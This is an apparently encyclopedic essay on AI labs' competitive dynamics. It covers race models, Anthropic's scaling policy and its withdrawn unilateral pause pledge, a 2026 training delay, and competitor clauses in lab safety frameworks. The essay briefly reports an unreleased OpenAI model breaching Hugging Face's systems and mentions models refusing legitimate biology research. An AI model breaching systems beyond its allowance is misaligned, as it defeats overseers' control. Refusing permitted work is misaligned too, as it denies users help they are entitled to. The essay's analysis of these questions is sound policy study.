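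Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the late summer of 2026, doubts that setting an example is enough. He thinks Anthropic's standards have limited reach unless the labs trust and communicate with one another, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). A Race to the Top through recruitment doesn't require trust, since a company may copy a practice just to stop losing candidates. But that only works for practices that candidates care about and that don't slow the company much.

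Even widespread imitation might not reduce risk by much. Gan models a period in which AI takes over AI research and three labs race at full speed, each spending 5 percent of its computing power on safety. For illustration, he assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every lab had to spend 25 percent on safety instead, the chance would fall only to 53.6 percent, a much smaller reduction than a shared slowdown would bring. In the entry table, the safety advantages of entering would then be smaller than its supporters hope, so a smaller acceleration would cancel them.

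Anthropic's influence on policy is also disputed. Amodei writes in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, a California AI safety law, when supporting it was politically dangerous, and that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. More recently, however, someone leaked a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thinks the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that the company has consistently called only for regulation that would give it an advantage over its competitors. If he is right, this influence could make the numbers in the "enter" row worse.

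### Whether entry speeds up the field

OpenAI is the clearest precedent. Its founders set it up in 2015 partly as a safety-minded alternative to Google. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company released a rival chatbot four months later. Google had already built similar language models, though, so ChatGPT may have sped up products more than the underlying research. OpenAI also trained the people who later founded Anthropic, a second safety-minded entrant.

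Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then adopted a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Zarkesh still believes the founders were sincere. His explanation is that if you think your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify.

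Since an act can be a whole plan, the founders of a careful lab should score "enter and stay just behind the leaders" only if they expect to stay there. If they will probably feel pressure to lead once they have investors and customers, they should include that pressure in the plan and score the plan with the higher chance of early arrival.

*Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, lists the ways Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated AI. Its research pushed the frontier forward, and Chinese labs may have made faster progress through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Competition from Anthropic may also have led OpenAI and Google to concentrate more on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He also credits the company for its alignment research and for raising public awareness of the risks.

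Calvin complains, among other things, that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, that it spends heavily on faster AI research, and that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Amodei replies that these are ordinary business. They are good evidence that Anthropic is trying to speed up its own work, but the entry calculation depends on how much later powerful AI would arrive if Anthropic didn't exist. Other companies might have bought the same chips and hired many of the same researchers.

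There may also be limits to how much extra effort can change the date. In Gan's model, a lab that puts 25 percent of its computing power into capability research needs 22.1 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At 50 percent, it needs 18 months. The difference is modest because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in both cases, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. These figures come from an invented scenario and cover only the last stretch of development, so they can't show how much Anthropic changed the pace from 2021 onwards.

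The effect of entry is also hard to learn from history, because people found AI labs when they think that powerful AI is getting closer. New labs and rapid progress would therefore appear together even if the labs had no effect on the field. A founder using the causal rule should ignore the part of the correlation that comes from this timing. A founder using the evidential rule would count it against entry only if she didn't already know why she expected rapid progress.

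### Three models of a race

The best-known early model of how competition affects AI safety is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

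If the teams know one another's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If it chose more, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and win. If a new entrant reduced the lead to 0.15, the maximum would fall to 0.25, and the risk of disaster would rise from 50 to 75 percent.

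Extra teams tend to reduce the leader's margin. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is one third with two teams, one quarter with three and one sixth with five. With an enmity of 1, the average risk of disaster is then 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. In the model, teams may also take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. But an entrant that pulled far ahead would lower the risk in the model, because it could take precautions and still win. A careful lab that enters the race should therefore care about the size of its lead, not just whether it has one.

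*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that close competition leads to risk-taking. Players in a short race were more inclined to choose unsafe development if they had fallen behind or if their opponent had chosen it. If real labs behave similarly, a careful entrant that overtakes a rival could make the rival less careful. However, these patterns come from exploratory analyses not registered in advance, and the players risked only their own losses, while an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

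Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of competitors affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at all cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which reduces the risk of doom but delays arrival. Their main result is that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does. This weakens the defence that other companies would have used Anthropic's chips and researchers anyway, because splitting resources among more firms can bring AGI sooner even if the entrant adds nothing to the total.

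Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of this size the market is on. Gan finds a similar result for the number of competitors. In his model, each lab gets the full benefit of its own extra speed but counts only its share of the added danger. Adding labs therefore makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab brings its own danger, the labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

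In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026; first appeared December 2025) asks why the fear of catastrophe doesn't stop the race. Economists usually expect a firm to delay an irreversible investment if a mistake would be very costly. In Tan's model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets almost the whole prize, and a catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it.

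In an invented example with a single decision, the prize is worth 100, each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the first deployment has a 20 percent chance of causing one. A player who deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, while a player who waits and lets the rival deploy expects −200. Deploying first is better by 80, and that would be true even if the loss were a million. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect", because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases and cancels out. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, which is better than either expected result. The "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

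The calculation assumes that a rival will deploy if the player waits. Tan justifies this by modelling a race already underway, in which the rival accelerates by default. But if the rival is hurrying only because it expects the first player to hurry, each player is treating the other's behaviour as fixed when its own behaviour helps to cause it. Other models, in which labs can restrain one another, give different results.

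The cancellation also assumes that the risk is the same whoever deploys first, and supporters of careful entry reject that assumption. If the careful player has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival has a 30 percent chance, deploying first is worth −120 and waiting is worth −300. The fear of catastrophe then becomes a reason to race, and that reason gets stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. If the rival also believes it is the careful one, it will reach the same conclusion.

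### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control, yet racing "to build it first". They also accuse it of using its safety branding to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They also include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). By November 24, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

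In its own announcement, according to Constantin, the center accuses Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The coalition acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but complains that only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. That could be true even if the risk of catastrophe would be higher without Anthropic, so it doesn't settle whether joining the race was a mistake. Some critics make a stronger claim. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

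Responding to critics, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create a race to the top by showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. In an essay he published later in November, Amodei argues that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

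Nate Soares, who signed the statement and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to how AI companies use the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says their excuse is that they can't stop it from coming but can race more safely than the competition. He isn't sure what a company should do if that is true, but he thinks anyone who chooses to build superintelligence takes on an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

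Soares's objection adds to the entry table the option of entering and then trying to make early arrival less likely. If entry alone raised the chance of early arrival to 60 percent, the risk would be 14 percent. If the lab also persuaded governments to slow everyone down, and this cut the chance to 30 percent, the risk would be 9.5 percent. Karpf likewise argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation affects which uses of a technology make money. He believes Amodei's concern about the risks is genuine, but notes that it didn't lead Amodei to delay taking Anthropic public. Amodei still thinks stopping is infeasible, but he now proposes laws to limit the speed of AI development, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model.

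## Pausing alone: Anthropic's pledge, its withdrawal and the 2026 delay

A lab that has joined the race can still stop if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards. For more than two years, Anthropic's published policy implied that it would do so even if other labs did not. The company withdrew that pledge in February 2026 and nine months later announced a short delay in training its next model.

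### The 2023 pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) explains in a post about the policy's latest rewrite that the original was built on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

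According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A footnote would have let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. But many people seem to have read the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

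Anthropic also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, which might then become industry standards or shape new laws. It expected that no company could achieve some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time anyone needed them. It thus hoped to change the probabilities of the states, making its rivals more likely to be working under similar rules if Anthropic ever had to pause.

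Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

The thresholds created less agreement about the risks than Anthropic had hoped. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A lab that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold will find it hard to persuade its rivals to stop at that threshold.

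### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights, now appear only as industry recommendations.

Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on what several developers do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The developers with the weakest safeguards would then determine how fast the field moved, and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

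Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. As Williams and Freund report, he acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause alone. He emphasises how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and argues that the highest level of security, meant to withstand the most capable states, isn't currently possible. He also thinks sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

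Williams and Freund reacted badly to the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They agree that the collective action problem is real. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models every three to six months, and the new roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

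But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have damaged its reputation, and they don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits a high risk while justifying deployment. They are less worried than some other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

They also worry that other companies will copy the weakening, since many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If Anthropic calls its own commitments unrealistic, others may lower theirs without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Withdrawing a pledge can therefore change rivals' behaviour, as making one can, and an assessment of version 3.0 should include that effect.

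### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the new policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What it commits to |
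|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed until it does |
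| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

None of these requires a delay if a careless rival also has a highly capable model. Anthropic thinks pausing alone in that case would make the world less safe.

The old policy also depended on competitors, because its escape clause let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if rivals didn't have similar ones. But as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. In that case, the old policy gave it a reason to keep the stronger safeguards, while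 the new one leaves the weaker ones in place.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, mostly to clarify definitions and adjust how it reports on risk. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic. Anthropic may already have activated part of it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic announced the activation in November.

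### The arithmetic of a lone pause

When Anthropic warns of a less safe world, it compares pausing with continuing in the case where rivals carry on. It may be right about that case and still be wrong to continue, because a pause could make rivals less likely to carry on. The table below gives invented figures for the catastrophe risk of pausing and of continuing.

| Act | Rivals pause | Rivals continue |
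|---|---|---|
| Continue | 12% | 20% |
| Pause | 5% | 22% |

Neither act dominates, because pausing is better if the lab's rivals pause and continuing is better if they don't. If the chance that the rivals pause is 10 percent whatever the lab does, the risk is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.2 percent if the lab continues and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 22 = 20.3 percent if it pauses, so continuing is better. A Savage-style assessment would favour continuing whenever that chance is the same for both acts and below about 22 percent.

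If rivals have a 10 percent chance of pausing when the lab continues and a higher chance, *p*, when it pauses, the risk of pausing is 22 percent minus 17 percent times *p*. That falls below 19.2 percent once *p* exceeds about 16.5 percent, so the pause would need to raise the chance by only 6.5 percentage points. In terms of dependency hypotheses, the lab should pause if it thinks the chance that its rivals would stop only if it stopped first is more than 6.5 percentage points higher than the chance that they would stop only if it kept going.

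The result depends heavily on how dangerous it is to pause alone. If that risk were 25 percent instead of 22, *p* would have to exceed 29 percent, nearly three times the chance when the lab continues. So Anthropic's argument holds only if pausing alone adds a lot of risk or rivals would barely react.

Williams and Freund believe that a pause would have been a credible signal of how seriously Anthropic took the risks, and might have prompted others to tackle the collective action problem. Rivals quickly copied Anthropic's 2023 policy, but a lab gives up much less by publishing a framework than by halting development, so this is weak evidence that they would copy a pause. They might instead use the time to win Anthropic's customers.

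Labs might also pause together because the same test results alarmed them all. Suppose rivals have a 25 percent chance of pausing if the lab pauses and a 10 percent chance if it continues, but only because of this shared alarm. Under the evidential rule, the risk is 17.75 percent for pausing and 19.2 percent for continuing, which favours pausing. The causal rule uses the same probability of rivals pausing whether the lab pauses or continues. If the lab is equally likely to do either, that probability is 17.5 percent, and the risk is about 19.0 percent for pausing and 18.6 percent for continuing, which favours continuing. A lab that defends a pause on the grounds that labs tend to stop together should therefore say whether its own pause would cause the others to stop.

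### Promising in advance and deciding in a crisis

A lab can influence its rivals before it has to decide whether to pause. If it credibly pledges in public to stop at a certain level of danger, rivals can plan to stop there too without fearing that it will overtake them. Suppose such a pledge raises the chance that rivals will pause from 10 to 20 percent, and that the lab can no longer affect their decision by the time that level is reached.

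| Plan | Chance that rivals pause | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make no pledge and continue | 10% | 19.2% |
| Make the pledge and keep it | 20% | 18.6% |
| Make the pledge and break it | 20% | 18.4% |

Before the crisis, making and keeping the pledge is better than making none. Once the crisis comes, the pledge has already influenced rivals, and the lab can lower the risk by another 0.2 percentage points by breaking it. But if rivals foresee this, they won't believe the pledge, their chance of pausing stays at 10 percent, and the risk goes back to 19.2 percent. The lab can therefore apply the causal rule correctly both times and reach opposite conclusions, because before the crisis it can still influence its rivals' choices.

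With these figures, the conflict arises when the pledge raises the chance to between about 16.5 and 22 percent. If the chance is higher, the lab would want to pause in the crisis anyway, and if it is lower, the pledge isn't worth keeping even when judged in advance. A lab in this position can make its pledge more believable by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it. The reputational damage that Williams and Freund describe helps make the pledge believable, while an escape clause makes it less so.

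A more flexible pledge would be to pause if rivals do and continue if they don't. The risk is then 5 percent if rivals pause and 20 percent if they don't, the same as for the better unconditional act in each case. With a 10 percent chance that rivals pause, the overall risk is 18.5 percent, lower than for either unconditional act. Choosing the conditional pledge on these grounds is a dominance argument, which requires act-state independence, meaning that the lab's choice doesn't affect whether rivals pause. That condition fails if an unconditional pause would lead rivals to pause but a conditional pledge would not, for example because every lab is waiting for the others to stop first. An unconditional pause that raised the chance of rivals pausing above about 21 percent would be safer than a conditional pledge that left it at 10 percent.

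Anthropic's second commitment has this difficulty. It applies only when strong evidence shows that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for their safety, and those competitors may be waiting for similar evidence about Anthropic. The appendix partly addresses this, since Anthropic intends to publish evidence of its own safety work in the hope that others will do the same. The third commitment also helps a little, because a rival that adopts a better safeguard at moderate cost can expect Anthropic to try to match it, and so has less to fear from going first.

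Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes instead that a lab pause first and resume if nobody follows. The lab would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Its researchers would move to alignment and product work.

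In the example, suppose that a short trial of this kind raises the risk only from 20 to 20.5 percent if rivals continue. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20.5 = 18.95 percent, so the trial is better than continuing even if it has no effect on the rivals. It stays better as long as falling behind adds less than about 0.8 percentage points to the risk if rivals continue.

Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than simply to pause. A conditional promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors are doing and why, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. His own plan partly shares this problem, because the lab must still judge whether its rivals' response is good enough to continue the pause.

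Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause. But Alexander also wants to preserve the option of what he calls plan C, in which careful companies build a lead and then use it to work on safety, releasing their system just before less careful rivals catch up. This resembles Anthropic's first commitment, which requires a delay only while the company is ahead.

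Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C in practice means accelerating because one believes one's own side is the good one. The plan also depends on rivals not speeding up in response. If they speed up as much as the careful company does, the company will reach the dangerous stage sooner but have no extra time to spend there.

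### The 2026 delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

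He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant as a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

Research continues during both measures, so neither is a pause of the kind the 2023 policy implied, and Amodei still rejects stopping. But Anthropic adopted them without waiting for its rivals, though its commitments on competitors did not require it to. Amodei hopes to formalise these first steps over time.

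The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it loses control, and that no progress happens during the waits. The waits would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also criticises Anthropic for not adopting the longer wait on its own, because he believes anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

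Anthropic could reply that delaying its own work would not necessarily delay a catastrophe. In the lone-pause table, the risk goes up when the lab stops and its rivals don't. Häggström's principle supports a longer wait only if it would postpone the catastrophe or make it less likely.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects of both measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's results for two milestones: a "superhuman AI researcher", which would fully automate AI research, and an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

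| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automated white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
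| 60- to 90-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automated white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he stresses that those for the longer wait are highly uncertain. He thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. His figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

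Most of the six weeks is made up later because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Researchers can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the model they eventually train will benefit from them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls the result an algorithmic overhang and therefore proposes a wait that restricts the use of new models but lets training continue. The post also warns that if a wait blocked further training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions of a model for safety tests.

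A waiting period also loses some of its effect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the last, an invented figure. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do the work that would take 14 / 1.2 = 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 2.3 days. Six such waits would delay them by 14 days, compared with the 84 in Häggström's calculation. If each model doubled the speed of research, six waits would delay them by 42 days.

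The losses add up as each new model has to wait, so a 14-day rule can delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would provide about four months, which is still small compared with what Amodei has said he wants. He argued in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

These figures measure time, not how Anthropic uses it. If six weeks of work stops a rival or a government from stealing the model's weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. Preventing the theft would lower the numbers in the "pause" row of the lone-pause table.

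The estimates also describe what happens if a wait is in force, not how likely rivals are to adopt one. If Anthropic waits alone, the wait may do less than the estimates suggest. If Anthropic would have reached superintelligence 20 days before its nearest rival and delayed itself by 37 days, the rival would get there first and the world would gain only 20 days. If Anthropic was already behind, the world might gain nothing.

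The wait could also be more valuable if rivals followed it. Suppose Anthropic's experiment showed that a waiting period was practical, and so raised the chance of a 60-day rule for every frontier lab by 10 percentage points. By Gould and Bostock's figures, such a rule would add 89 days to the effect of a 14-day wait, so the experiment's influence alone would add almost nine days on average. That is more than the estimated direct effect of the pretraining delay. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique. But a rival that learns about a six-week delay may see it as a chance to catch up.

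## Judging a model's risk against competitors' models

Several AI labs have said that how strong their safeguards should be may depend on how well their rivals protect similar models. Their reasoning, which resembles Anthropic's case against pausing alone, is that if a poorly protected model is already available, a second one may make the world only slightly more dangerous.

Absolute risk is the total risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world without that model. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. But an AI lab can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work more than a search engine does, even if it doesn't know how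 likely a biological attack is.

### Choosing a baseline

A lab can compare its model with human performance, the technology of a past year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers must measure human performance more rigorously and report it more openly before they can compare it meaningfully with AI.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model looks dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a biological catastrophe was 2 percent with the tools available in 2023, and that a new model would raise it to 5 percent if no similar model existed. But a rival has already released a similar model, so the chance is already 5 percent, and the new model would raise it only to 5.5 percent. The new model's marginal risk is 3 percentage points against the 2023 baseline and half a point against the rival's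 model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names these two kinds of comparison. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of safety frameworks found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

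Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. But when OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A competitor's release can therefore affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient, but not whether it classifies its own model as High.

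### The competitor clauses

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that it can "rigorously confirm" what has happened and meets these conditions:

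- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

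Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made the company's safety measures depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that provision in September 2025, but it could still lower its security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models, and Amazon makes a similar comparison.

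As written, Meta's approach is the most far-reaching. Its February 2025 framework counts a model as a critical risk only if some catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test could exempt two equally dangerous models, because each could enable the scenario without the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

Anthropic broadened its clause before removing it. In 2023, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have used it only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it applied whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the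 US government to act.

Anthropic no longer needs such an exception under version 3.0 of its policy, but it can still use marginal risk to justify a decision to go ahead. According to Williams and Freund, who also worked on the GovAI brief, the company's board must then approve the report explaining the decision, and so must its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

OpenAI's clause is probably still in force, though perhaps not for long. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, it told reporters it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applies the framework's existing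 thresholds to its Astra model, and no replacement framework seems to have appeared since.

OpenAI also has a separate document for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and its sections on assessing and reducing risk make no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI would presumably still have to satisfy this rule if it used its competitor clause.

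### Why a lab might match its rivals

Strong safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Safeguards can also inconvenience honest users, for instance when a model refuses to help a biologist with legitimate research.

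A lab may reasonably accept these costs if they prevent a catastrophe. But suppose an attacker can switch within minutes to an equally capable model that has no safeguards. The lab's safeguards then make its own model safer but do little to reduce the total risk. If a safeguard would lower the total risk from 5 to 4.9 percent, and the same money spent on alignment research would lower it to 4.5 percent, the lab should spend the money on research. A lab that insists on the safeguard anyway may also lose customers to the careless developer whose model has none.

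The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects judging a model's risk against competitors' models. It compares AI developers to a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a pandemic. The laboratory would have about an 11 percent chance of causing one within a year, and other careless laboratories would not reduce that chance. The post adds that its argument does not depend on there being many developers. It puts the number at the frontier at only three to ten, so one developer's share of the total risk should be between a tenth and a third.

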